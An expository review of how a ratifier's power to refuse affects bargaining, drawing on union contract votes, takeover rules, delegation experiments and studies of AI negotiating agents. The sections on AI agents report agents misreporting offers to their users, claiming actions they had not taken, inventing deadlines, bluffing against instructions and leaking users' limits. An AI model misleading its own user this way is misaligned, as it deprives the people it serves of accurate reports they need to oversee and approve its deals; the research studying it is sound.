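Even so, the comparison with Boeing suggests that a ratifier's refusal puts pressure on the counterparty only if the counterparty wants an agreement soon. The 71 percent vote against the United deal was larger than the vote in Boeing workers' second rejection, but by the blog's account it brought no extra money overall. United saved on wages every month the talks continued, while Boeing lost money every day its factories stood idle.

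The delay at United was longer than usual, but rejections tend to accompany slow negotiations. Von Nordenflycht and Kochan studied 199 airline contracts from 1982 to 2002 and found that members had rejected at least one tentative agreement in 19 percent of cases. Those contracts took an average of 18.5 months from the date the old contract became open to amendment, while the rest took 13. The votes may not explain all of the difference, because a hostile relationship can both slow the talks and make a rejection more likely. Only 3 percent of the contracts involved a strike.

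### Members who approve a deal before the employer does

About 3,200 machinists at Boeing's military aircraft factories around St. Louis had been on strike for nearly seven weeks when, in September 2025, their union wrote its own contract without consulting the company. Members usually vote on terms the company has already accepted, but this time a majority approved the contract first. It included average guaranteed raises of 20 percent over four years and a $10,000 bonus. If Boeing had agreed, the strike would have ended at once. Boeing said it would not consider the terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Blasts Union Offer After Striking Workers Approved Terms* (2025).

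The vote showed that the members would accept 20 percent, and Boeing no longer had to worry that they would reject what their officials had signed. But it did not stop the members from accepting less later, so it only resembled Schelling's advice to commit first and leave the other side with the last chance to avoid a breakdown. A real commitment would have had to make lower offers impossible or very damaging for the members to approve.

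Five weeks later, on the 84th day of the strike, members rejected Boeing's offer of a 24 percent raise over five years by 51 to 49 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Defense Workers Reject Latest Offer, Extending Strike* (2025). The offer came to just under 5 points a year, compared with 5 in the members' proposal. The two sides were close on wages by then, so the remaining dispute must have been about other terms or trust.

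### What refusals gained in the 1960s

The Boeing, Deere and United disputes made the news because they were large, but the best evidence on ordinary refusals is much older. Simkin (1967), in *Refusals to Ratify Contracts*, used the records of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, the government agency he directed. Its mediators sat in on 15,029 disputes between July 1965 and June 1967, and members voted down at least one tentative agreement in 1,937 of these, or 12.9 percent. The rate rose from 8.7 percent in the 1964 fiscal year to 14.2 percent in 1967. Mediators mostly joined difficult negotiations, so the rate for all contracts was certainly lower.

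He then asked the mediators what had happened to the terms after each refusal. They could answer for 1,543 cases, including 600 in which the refusal had started or prolonged a strike. Subtracting the strike cases from the total gives the figures for refusals without a strike.

| Final contract compared with the first one refused | All refusals | With a strike | Without a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
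| Same terms | 14% | 12% | 15% |
| Rearranged, at no extra cost | 19% | 18% | 21% |
| Less than 1 cent an hour more for each year | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| At least 1 cent an hour more for each year | 53% | 57% | 51% |

About half of the refusals brought a gain of at least a cent, and a strike made such a gain only slightly more likely. That small difference could understate how much strikes mattered. Simkin writes that when companies improved an offer without a strike, they did it to avoid one, so the threat was present whether or not workers struck. The table also counts a gain of one cent the same as a gain of ten, so strikes may have won larger raises without winning raises much more often.

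For a worker on $2.50 an hour with a three-year contract, an extra cent for each year of the contract comes to 0.4 percent of annual pay in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third, or 2.4 percent altogether. The strikes that ended with a gain lasted an average of 21½ extra days, which cost workers nearly 6 percent of a year's pay. The gain would have had to be about 2.5 cents to make up for the pay lost in the average strike. In the 43 percent of strike cases where the money improved by less than a cent or not at all, workers lost 19 days on average. Simkin concludes that few if any of those refusals paid off.

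The mediators' answers are also rough. They often had to estimate the value of a package themselves, and it was not always clear that the union's officials had truly agreed to the contract the members rejected. Simkin thinks perhaps 100 of the cases weren't real refusals, and that about half of the rest would show a gain of a cent or more.

A more serious problem is that the first offer depends on what the employer expects the members to do. Simkin reports that fear of a refusal sometimes led managers to hold something back. Suppose a company would give a 6 percent raise, and would offer it at once to a union whose officials could sign without a vote. If it expects the members to reject any first offer, it offers 5 percent and goes up to 6 after they vote no. The vote has only delayed a raise they would have had anyway, though it appears to have gained them a percentage point.

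There is also an error in the other direction, because a study of refusals leaves out any gains in the first agreements that passed. Most did pass, and some were presumably better than they would have been if the members had had no vote. The 53 percent therefore helps a union judge whether to reject an offer it has already received, but it doesn't show whether unions with a ratification vote do better than unions without one.

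The mediators thought that a quarter of the refusals were tactical. In some of these, a faction outside the negotiating committee had organised the vote. In a few other cases, which Simkin calls very rare, union leaders and managers had secretly designed a settlement for the members to reject, to get the refusal out of the way before bargaining seriously. Schelling had recommended proving that a constraint is real by letting a trial agreement fail, but the failure proves nothing if both sides know that it was intended.

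Members also voted no for reasons that a slightly better offer might not address. Mediators could name several causes for each refusal. The most common, in 425 of about 1,520 cases, was that workers compared their contract with agreements reached elsewhere. Politics within the union was a factor in 310 cases. An opposition group that wants to embarrass the leadership may reject a good contract because of who negotiated it. Skilled workers' dissatisfaction was a factor in 307 cases, where a raise for everybody could be an expensive way to win a few votes. In 286 cases, the leaders had misjudged members' feelings, as they evidently did at Boeing.

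No study as broad as Simkin's survey seems to cover recent years. Jacobin's *What to Do When Your Union Contract Is Voted Down* (2026) describes a meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2022 where executives from large unionised companies complained about ratification votes. Some of their contracts had failed several times by large margins before passing. The article is an opinion piece by someone who was delighted to hear this, and executives whose contracts passed easily had less reason to complain, so these cases may not be typical.

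### Shareholders who have to accept a takeover

When one company buys another, the target's managers usually negotiate the price, and its shareholders decide whether to accept it. The managers may want things that the shareholders don't, such as keeping their jobs, so takeovers are a useful test of what a ratifier does. In 2013 Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, changed how much shareholder support some buyers needed.

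The change concerned tender offers, in which the buyer offers to purchase shares directly from their owners. This can be much faster than an ordinary merger. Before 2013, a buyer generally needed 90 percent of the shares to complete the takeover without a shareholder vote. The new rule, section 251(h) of Delaware's corporation law, usually lets a buyer with a majority of the shares skip that vote.

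In theory, the 90 percent requirement works like the seven-vote rule in the nine-member union, getting the owners a higher price from some buyers and driving others away. But a buyer who won't pay the higher price can use an ordinary merger instead, which takes longer but needs fewer votes. This makes the 90 percent rule a weaker veto than it looks.

Boone, Broughman and Macias (2017), in *How Shareholder Approval Rules Affect the Forms of Mergers*, found evidence consistent with the idea that disagreements over a company's value had made the supermajority especially hard to obtain. They also looked for signs that managers had exploited the weaker requirement and found none. The new law seems to have had no effect on whether the target's chief executive kept a job after the merger or received a side-payment from it.

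That second result bears on whether ratification guards against a disloyal negotiator. If the 90 percent requirement had been restraining managers, they should have done better for themselves once it was gone. Perhaps the remaining majority requirement or directors' legal duties were enough to restrain them. Neither result shows that the higher threshold got shareholders a better price. A rule can make deals harder to close without raising the price, and any gain in the completed deals would have to be weighed against the bids that failed.

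### Answering to constituents in the laboratory

Experiments can remove strikes, legal deadlines and competing bidders, and can randomly assign negotiators to conditions. In *Accountability to Constituents* (1984), Ben-Yoav and Pruitt varied how accountable negotiators were to the people they represented and whether the two negotiators expected to cooperate in the future.

Stronger accountability led to more contentious bargaining and to deals worth less to the two sides combined when negotiators did not expect to cooperate later, but to deals worth more when they did.

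The same pressure from members could lead to deadlock or to a better deal. Suppose limits on night flights are worth 30 to flight attendants and would cost their airline 10, while extra back pay is worth 15 to them and would cost the airline 15. A union negotiator who wants to look tough to her members may insist on both and get neither. If she has to work with the airline's negotiator for years, she has a reason to avoid a fight but still needs something good to show her members. She can give up the back pay in exchange for the limits, which leaves the two sides 20 better off in total.

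Constituents of this kind, though, can make a negotiator afraid to concede but cannot reject a deal once she has agreed to it. At Boeing, members could still refuse the 25 percent offer that union officials had accepted. An experiment testing the Schelling conjecture would need to give only some groups the power to reject a deal, while keeping the negotiators' incentives the same.

The two sides' joint gain is also a different measure from the conjecture's, which is how much the constrained side gets. The joint gain can rise while the constrained side's share of it falls. If a friendlier negotiation raises the total from 80 to 100 and lowers the union's share from 60 to 55 percent, the union gets a smaller share but its gain still rises from 48 to 55.

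## Experiments with AI negotiators whose users must approve the deal

In PRESENT, Pan and colleagues' test for AI agents, a user can refuse a deal that their agent has accepted, which Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's constituents could not do. The same agents also play the same games without a user, for comparison.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, simulates the user, who has private information about what each deal is worth. The user briefs the agent before the talks, advises it when asked during them, and sees the exact terms before deciding whether to consent. The other agent has no user and works from a written description of its goals, as both agents do in the runs without a user.

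Pan and colleagues ran seven games with eight models from four developers, using the same model for both agents in a game. They ran each pairing of game and model 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for a total of 11,200 runs.

| Game | What the agents bargain over | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | price of one item | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | split of $100 | +25.9% |
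| Service Contract | hourly rate and length of a contract | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | price of a used bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | food, water and firewood for two campers | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

The average gain was 13.7 percent. The two games with no significant change involve several kinds of item that the two sides value differently, so an agent does well both by finding good trades and by holding firm. A failed negotiation counts as zero in every game except CaSiNo, where each camper gets 5 points. The averages therefore account for any deals that users lost by holding out, which studies of signed treaties omit.

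These gains are hard to compare in size because the games use different scales. In Buy-Sell, the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 90 to the buyer, and only the 50 in between counts as payout. If a user moves the split from 25 each to 30 for their own side, they gain a tenth of that 50, which the paper's formula counts as a gain of about 17 percent. In Car Sale, the seller's payout is the whole price. Raising the price from $13,500 to $13,800 also gains the seller a tenth of the range between their minimum and the list price, but it counts as a gain of only about 2 percent. In Service Contract, the two sides have only $5 an hour to divide, which may be why the effect of a user ranges from −22.9 percent for one model to +37.9 percent for another. The finding that payouts rose in five of the seven games is therefore more informative than the 13.7 percent figure.

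The gains also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gained 19.0 percent on average, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained an insignificant 1.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6 percent as an agent when its user was also GPT-5.6 Terra, so the gains can't be explained entirely by a strong model playing the user and coaching a weaker agent.

### Longer talks and harder claims

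Agents with a user made an average of 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for agents without one. In six of the seven games, they also conceded less with each offer. Their opening offers were more demanding on average, though not in every game. More demanding openings correlated with higher payouts, typically at 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Smaller concessions correlated with higher payouts more weakly, at 0.18.

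Agents also presented flexible wishes as fixed requirements more often when they had a user. This preference hardening occurred in 17.35 percent of runs with a user, compared with 2.92 percent of runs without one. In one run, the user explained that its target was ambitious but flexible, and warned the agent against claiming a firmer limit. The agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable".

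These bluffs seem to have achieved little, since their correlation with payout was 0.08. They may have helped more than that suggests if agents bluffed mainly when talks were going badly, because a bluff that rescued a poor negotiation would then look ineffective. Still, the other agent had no way to check the claim and no reason to think a real person stood behind it.

### What agents tell the users who have to approve

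The user does not see the talks, and in 14.3 percent of runs the agent misled or wrongly pressured its own user at least once. Misreporting, which includes misstating an offer and leaving out an important alternative, occurred in about 13 percent of runs. In 3.3 percent the agent claimed to have done something it had not, and in 2.5 percent it invented urgency. Although the game had no time limit, one agent gave its user two minutes to object before it would close the deal.

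This problem is much more common with some models than with others. The rate was 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the negotiations. Its labels scored 0.84 out of 1 when compared with one researcher's hand labels for 20 negotiations, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. That agreement is good, but the sample was small and only one person labelled it.

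Two of the published transcripts show that a user's right to refuse can catch some problems but not others. In one, a game about books, hats and balls, the other agent offered the user both hats, but the user's agent reported an offer of both hats and the ball. The user told it to accept. The program attaches the actual terms to every request for consent, so the user noticed that the ball was missing and refused, even though the agent blamed the mismatch on the system.

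In the $100 game, a user told its agent to offer $42 and to pay $43 only if the other side refused. The agent accepted $43 without offering $42, then reported that the other side had held firm. The user consented. The terms it saw were accurate this time, but they didn't show that the agent had skipped the $42 offer.

The second kind of error matters more for leverage. To decide whether to refuse, the user needs to know what a refusal would bring, and it can learn that only from the agent. An agent trying to finish can make refusal look pointless, but an agent can also make refusal look worthwhile. In one CaSiNo run with a user on each side, an agent advised its user to reject a deal worth 16 points and push for more. The user concluded in its private reasoning that it should consent but refused anyway, so at least in that run, the refusal hardly came from a ratifier with firm views of its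 own.

Misleading a user didn't pay either. The correlation between an agent's misreporting and its payout was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Whether the gain comes from advice or from the power to refuse

Pan and colleagues also ran the games with less involved users. A passive user gives the agent the same written description that an agent without a user gets, answers every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and consents to every deal. With this user, the gain disappeared (−0.3 percent). An opening-only user gives normal guidance before the talks and is passive after that. With this user, the gain was 7.0 percent, about half of the 13.7 percent.

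The result for the passive user fits the Schelling conjecture and the view that users help by giving advice equally well. The passive user approves every deal, which gives the negotiator no leverage, and it also gives no advice. The result for the opening-only user is more informative because that user also approves every deal, so refusals cannot explain its 7.0 percent. The other half of the gain could come from advice during the talks, from refusals, or from both.

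In an appendix, Pan and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, which they ran with four of the eight models and some of the games. The user still briefs and advises the agent but no longer votes on the final deal, so the agent's acceptance closes it immediately.

| Version | Gain over no user | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Full user | 24.0% | 13.4% |
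| Full user without the final vote | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| User who can read the agents' talks | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Agent also has the user's private information | 24.2% | 15.8% |
| Opening-only user | 18.6% | 9.7% |
| Passive user | 0.9% | 8.5% |

The final vote added 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 22.5, each with a margin of error of 1.3 points, so nearly all of the gain in these games came from something other than the vote. Better information about the user's wishes doesn't explain it, because agents that had the private information in writing gained just as much from having a user. The remaining explanation is bargaining advice. In a published CaSiNo transcript, for instance, the user tells the agent to open with a strong but negotiable proposal, to give up water before food or firewood, and to keep the user's exact priorities private. The agents without a user had no such advice, and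 a few lines of it in their instructions might have produced a similar gain.

Agents also misled their users about two-thirds less often without the vote, presumably because they no longer had to describe a finished deal and ask for consent. Letting users read the talks did not make agents more accurate, although it may have helped users notice the errors.

The experiment leaves out most of what the conjecture requires, so it does not show that a right to refuse gives no leverage. The other agent's instructions state that accepting an offer ends the negotiation immediately, and they do not mention that its opponent has a user who can refuse. The agent can learn about the user during the talks, from a remark or from a notice that the user has declined, but at the start it has no reason to offer more to satisfy a ratifier. In the 100-unit example, by contrast, the counterparty conceded 60 because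 it knew in advance that 50 would fail.

The simulated user is also not very hawkish. It has the same payoffs that its agent is supposed to pursue, and Pan and colleagues told it that missing a target is not reason enough to reject a proposal. This was a sound way to keep the user from inventing limits. But in theory, a ratifier who shares the negotiator's goals and has been told to be lenient should add no leverage in a single vote. Greater patience could help after a refusal, but a deal in these games is worth the same on turn 39 as on turn 3, so neither side loses anything by waiting until the turns run out.

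The agents' instructions also treat an agent's own proposals as already authorised, so a user may have no vote on a deal that their own agent proposed and the other agent accepted. In the version without a final vote, users may still get a chance to refuse, because an agent can ask its user during the talks whether to accept. In the CaSiNo transcript, the agent asked its user this, and the user approved the same terms twice.

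The paper doesn't report how often users refused or how often talks failed, so it's hard to tell whether the final vote made little difference because refusals were rare or because they were common and achieved nothing. The paper also gives no payouts for runs with a user on each side. In the Ultimatum game, where the total is fixed at $100, two users can't both gain at each other's expense. Their advice might cancel out, or their agents might use up all their turns and get nothing.

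### An experiment on the right to refuse

To isolate the effect of the vote, an experiment would have to hold the advice constant. Suppose two agents divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. In every version, the first agent gets the same written instructions, including bargaining advice, and cannot consult anyone. The ratifier is a rule that approves any share at or above some minimum, and the agents can keep bargaining after a refusal.

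| Version | Can the ratifier refuse? | Does the other agent hear about a ratifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | no |
| Hidden veto | yes | no |
| Announced veto | yes | yes |
| Bluff | no | yes |

If the conjecture is right, the first agent will do better with an announced veto than in the baseline, and the other agent's offers will improve before any deal is refused. A hidden veto can help only by sending deals back. If the bluff works as well as the announced veto, the other agent is responding to the claim of a veto, and the real power to refuse adds nothing. PRESENT mostly resembles the hidden veto, with a lenient ratifier.

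The ratifier's minimum should vary too, from one low enough to change nothing to one high enough to rule out any deal. Experiments could usefully compare an announcement that states the minimum with one that says only that a user must approve. The vaguer announcement is the AI version of "I have to ask my boss", and Schelling's reasoning suggests that it would be much weaker.

Such a test would need fewer resources than PRESENT, since it could start with one game, a few models and a fixed rule in place of a simulated user. It would show how AI agents respond to a veto, but not the minimum a real person would insist on.

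### Deals that people might refuse

Human approval can improve the terms only if people would reject something their agents would sign. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how 216 people and several language models traded in the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has private values for the other colours. Players take turns proposing a swap, which the other two accept or decline, and the game ends after nine proposals. The human players could keep their gains in cash.

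The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024. They started with the same chips and values as the human groups, but each played only against copies of itself. With three colours, people captured 59 percent of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o captured 62 percent, so their overall performance looked similar.

In the trades that went through, people offered about one chip for each chip they received, and the proposer gained $1.21 on average. GPT-4o offered about 1.8 chips for each chip it received and gained 44 cents. Models sometimes proposed trades that would lose them money, although the researchers had told them not to. A person who could veto such trades would have had an obvious reason to do so.

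Human players also declined each other's proposals more often than the models did. This doesn't show that people are stricter ratifiers, because the two groups were judging different offers. People asked for more, and a person who turned down a stingy offer might have accepted one of GPT-4o's generous ones. A fair comparison would show both groups the same offers. Also, no one in this experiment reviewed a deal made on their behalf, and people may be more or less strict when checking an agent's work than when trading for themselves. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones may give away less.

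In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three chip-trading games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each game. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could use or ignore. A Coach commented on the player's own idea. A Delegate acted for the player. All three used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions that made it better at the game than people. Players could act without help on any turn.

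Players often changed or ignored suggestions from the Advisor or Coach, and their trades moved back towards those people make without help. They also liked having this control, since 44 percent preferred the Advisor and only 19 percent the Delegate. But the AI's proposals created more total gain than the players' own, and only access to the Delegate significantly increased what groups earned together.

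These results support one premise of the conjecture, that people and their agents would choose different deals. They give less support to the idea that the person's choice leads to better terms. The Advisor's users edited proposals before anyone else saw them, so their objections put no pressure on a counterparty. The total gain also differs from one player's share of it, since a player who rejects a suggestion could reduce the total and still keep more.

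Zhu and colleagues found that players who weren't using a Delegate gained 21.6 percent more when others in their group were, because the Delegates proposed better trades. The evidence that Delegates benefited their own users was only suggestive. A user who had to approve each trade might therefore question why the other players were gaining so much. Refusing could win the user a larger share next time, or it could lose a trade that was good for everyone. The researchers suggest a compromise in which the Delegate acts by default and the user has a short period to veto the move.

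People may also want to refuse deals because their agent has broken its instructions. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on tasks such as disputing a refund or selling a bicycle. His test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, which combine each of 252 situations with each of seven tactics used by the other side. The other side follows a fixed program, so every model faces the same opponent.

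The simulated user sets two thresholds. The agent may accept anything above the higher one without asking and must never accept anything below the lower one. In between, it has to get the user's approval. For example, someone selling a bicycle might let the agent accept $500 or more, forbid anything under $400, and want to be asked about a price of $450. In 30 percent of situations, the user raises the lower threshold partway through. In 10 percent of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, and the agent should walk away.

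Across all the models, 48 percent of agreements involved at least one breach of the agent's duty to its user, with rates for individual models ranging from 18 to 96 percent. Liu turned the models' reasoning off or set it low, so the same models might do better in normal use. Even so, a high rate of completed deals doesn't show that users would be happy with them.

The 48 percent does not measure how many deals users would refuse. It includes deals below the user's lower limit, which the user would certainly reject, but also deals that the agent should have asked about and didn't. When asked, the simulated user approves any price at or above the lower limit, so the seller above would have accepted $450. Other breaches concern information, such as telling the other side about a medical diagnosis. In those cases the price may be fine, and refusing the deal would not take the information back.

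One of these leaks can destroy a negotiator's leverage. Depending on the model, agents revealed the lowest terms their user would accept in 2 to 80 percent of runs. Liu measured the effect of this leak using a simple programmed agent that bargained carefully. Without the leak, the agent won an average of 70 percent of what a faithful agent could have gained above the user's limit. When he added one sentence stating that limit, it won nothing. For a seller with a limit of $400 and a best available price of $500, the leak would lower the average result from $470 to $400.

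Liu's fixed opponent is designed to exploit every leak, and he notes that current language models often fail to use a limit they have learned. Still, the result complicates the advice to tell the counterparty about a ratifier. A credible message that the user will refuse anything under $480 could raise the price, but revealing that the user will approve $400 gives the counterparty a target. To use the veto as leverage, an agent has to make the user's power to refuse believable without revealing the lowest price the user would accept.

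## A human veto compared with a limit written into the agent

If firmness gets better terms, a human may not need to approve the deal. The *principal*, the person or firm an agent works for, could tell the agent never to accept less than 60 of the 100 units, then let it negotiate without further involvement. A human may feel awkward about refusing an offer or take a week to answer, and a coded limit avoids both problems. If the limit gets the same 60 units, human approval adds nothing to the agent's leverage.

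This objection is right in the simplest case. Suppose the agent cannot accept less than 60, nobody can change that, and the counterparty knows both facts. The counterparty then concedes 60, just as it did for a ratifier who would refuse anything lower. But most principals can change their agent's instructions whenever they like.

### Refusing a deal and relaxing a limit

Someone who supervises an AI agent may be able both to refuse deals that the agent would have signed and to relax a limit in its instructions, which allows deals that the limit had ruled out. The power to refuse can push the counterparty to offer more, but the power to relax a limit gives the counterparty a reason to hold out.

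Suppose the talks stall because the agent's limit is 60 and the counterparty offers 50. The agent reports back, and the principal, who would rather have 50 than nothing, lowers the limit. A counterparty that expects this never offers 60, so the limit only delays an even split.

The table shows what the agent's side gets if everybody knows the arrangement and the counterparty makes its final offer accordingly.

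| Arrangement | Counterparty would accept any positive share | Counterparty needs at least 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 60 that nobody can lower | 60 | no deal |
| Limit of 60 that the principal would lower to get 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No limit, and a human approver who would take 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No limit, and a human approver who would refuse less than 60 | 60 | no deal |

A human who would accept 50 gives the agent little leverage as a ratifier, and a coded limit that the same human can change gives it no more. If the limit is locked at 60, adding a final human vote changes nothing unless the human would insist on more than 60.

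The locked limit and the demanding human produce the same results in the table. However, the locked limit can reject 50 units that its principal wanted, while a human who refuses 50 presumably has some reason to prefer no deal.

An intermediate case is a limit that the principal can lower, but only at a loss. Suppose the principal would lose *k* units, perhaps in reputation, by lowering it. When the talks stall at 50, the principal can lower the limit and get 50 − *k*, or keep it and get nothing, so the limit holds only if *k* is at least 50.

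Schelling suggests two ways to make a commitment harder to undo. A bettor could make the same bet with many people, so that the other side would have to track them all down to get him released. Schelling also imagines institutions whose business is to hold such commitments and that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them. For an AI agent, five executives might have to sign any change to the limit, or an outside company might control the limit and refuse all requests to change it until the talks end.

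### Instructions that the other side can see

One of Schelling's examples of a firm commitment is a messenger who carries an offer so far from home that nobody can reach him before the deadline. Economists later built on the idea that an agent can commit its principal and developed a theory of *strategic delegation*, in which a principal chooses an agent's contract partly for its effect on the opponent.

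*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which each player can send an agent and everyone knows the agents' contracts. It shows that any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, can become the only equilibrium of the game between the agents. Its example is two competing firms that choose how much to produce.

This is a strong result about visible contracts, but it doesn't favour the side that wants 60, because every split of the 100 units that leaves nothing over is Pareto optimal, including 40/60. If both sides can write visible contracts, the theory allows for cooperation as well as for one side gaining an advantage.

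A contract is a much weaker commitment when it is secret. If the counterparty can't see the agent's limit, the principal could write 60, or write 50 to avoid losing the deal, without changing the counterparty's offer. The counterparty therefore has no reason to treat the agent as any firmer than the principal. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that unobservable contracts cannot commit anyone if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

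Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. A firm may pay its salesman in a way that makes him work hard or shields him from risk, and this can also make him a tougher bargainer. His opponents know that firms have to pay salesmen in roughly this way, so they can believe he will bargain harder even if they never see his contract. An AI agent doesn't need a commission to work hard, so its case is probably closer to the one in which secret instructions commit nobody. However, a model may have bargaining habits that its opponents know about, and those might have some of the same effect.

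In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection usually leaves both with nothing. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested delegation in this game. A responder whose delegate's incentives were hidden got a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), sending a delegate helped whichever player did so when the other side could see the delegate's incentives.

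Fershtman and Gneezy also found that proposers gained by using a delegate even though the delegate committed them to nothing. Some of the benefit of an agent may therefore come from something other than firmness, and researchers who only compare people who use agents with people who don't could wrongly attribute that benefit to firmness.

Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment comes close to comparing a veto with a published limit. Two players divide 12 euros. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing. In one version, the responder sets a private minimum and the proposer makes an offer without seeing it, like a negotiator whose approver has said nothing. In another, the proposer sees the minimum first. The responder can raise it afterwards but not lower it, so she can still refuse an offer but can't accept one below the minimum she first set.

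In theory, the responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer can get only 2 without a deal. Responders did use their power to commit, but only to demand about half, or little more. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. A coded limit doesn't have these motives, although they may influence the person who writes it.

Making the minimum visible also prevented failed negotiations, and the players eventually captured almost all of the available gains. When minimums were private, responders often rejected small offers, even late in the experiment. A human who will reject any offer below 60 might therefore help both sides by publishing that number before the agents start.

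Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum and a penalty for abandoning it, and proposers saw both. For example, a responder who demands 6 and would pay a penalty of 2 for accepting less still gains by accepting 3, so her real minimum is only about 2. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the demand credible. This is good evidence for distinguishing a limit from the ability to relax it, though the participants were people, not AI agents.

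In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. Theory predicts that owners will add the bonus, but they rarely did. Their choice was sensible because managers whose rivals had a different contract didn't respond as the theory assumed. Publishing an AI agent's limit could likewise fail to help its principal if the other side's agent ignores it.

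If both sides lock their agents' instructions, the risk of deadlock returns. Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, note that face-to-face bargaining works very well in the laboratory, but that bargaining in the real world often seems to break down. They attribute the difference to agents, who usually do the bargaining outside the laboratory.

### What people do with an override

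Pricing software raises the same problem. A shop may set its software to keep prices high, but a rival has less reason to rely on that if the manager can cut prices by hand. For the software to commit the firm, the manager's ability to override it has to be limited. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* cites Leisten's *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans* (2021) among the work on algorithms as commitment devices.

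People seem reluctant to give up the power to override an agent. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants played a repeated game of price competition and could adopt an algorithm capable of keeping prices high when it played against itself. In one version the algorithm took over completely, and in another the participant could override each decision. Many people adopted the algorithm in both versions, but adoption was consistently higher when they could override it.

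People who could override the pricing algorithm often did, rejecting the high prices it suggested, and the algorithm ended up making competition stronger. Cutting a price to win a rival's customers differs from lowering a limit to rescue a deal, but in both cases the person gives up a firm position for an immediate gain. If a company buys an AI negotiator because it can override the agent's limits, that override may weaken the limits.

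Removing every override could be worse, since people sometimes have information that the software lacks. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied human interventions in a pricing algorithm and found that some harmed the business while others helped. They also found that software could predict how good an intervention would be, which would let a firm block the bad ones.

Something similar might work for a bargaining limit. The software could allow a reduction only if, say, the market price had fallen by 10 percent, and not merely because the talks were stuck. The condition should be one the counterparty can't bring about, because otherwise the counterparty will try to.

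### A supply contract negotiated by language models

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, provide evidence on limits and patience in AI agents. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller who can make a product for 30 a unit negotiates a quantity and a total payment with a buyer who resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

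Every agent had instructions to reject a contract that would lose it money. In the main set of negotiations, the three weakest models still produced a loss-making contract for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Most of these contracts came from two older models without a reasoning mode, GPT-4o-mini (36.2 percent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 percent). The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the weakest group, was 2.9 percent.

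A written instruction works only as reliably as the model follows it. In most of the bad contracts, a buyer agreed to pay more than the goods were likely to bring in, which takes some arithmetic to notice. "Never accept less than 60" should be easier to follow than "never lose money", though the study didn't compare them. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, so that enforcing the limit no longer depends on the model.

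Some models bargained harder than others with no human involved. When the stronger GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini negotiated with each other, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer as the seller and made an average profit of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini in the same role. Results also differed between companies' models. Against the other companies' best models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 67 percent of the gains as a buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller. An opponent who knows which model an agent uses may learn something about how firm the agent will be, even if the agent's instructions are secret.

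Patience had the biggest effect on how the agents split the gains. Both agents' instructions stated each side's patience as a discount factor. Buyers got 70.9 percent of the gains when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2 percent when the values were reversed. Theory predicts about 91 and 13 percent, so the results moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split.

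Liang and Xu report that patience, the strongest influence they tested, accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But all the factors they varied explain only about 15 percent of the total variation, so patience explains about 14 percent of it.

They also separate the patience written in an agent's prompt, which can be any number the principal chooses, from the principal's real patience. When a seller's real patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt gave it as 0.9. The results for buyers were less consistent. When a buyer's real patience was 0.9, five of the nine models did better if the prompt gave it as 0.7, perhaps because they agreed sooner.

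This apparently easy leverage relied on a number that the experiment made believable by giving it to both agents as a fact. In a real negotiation, the other side would have only the principal's word for it. Liang and Xu say that neither undisclosed patience nor a contest in which both principals choose what number to write has been tested.

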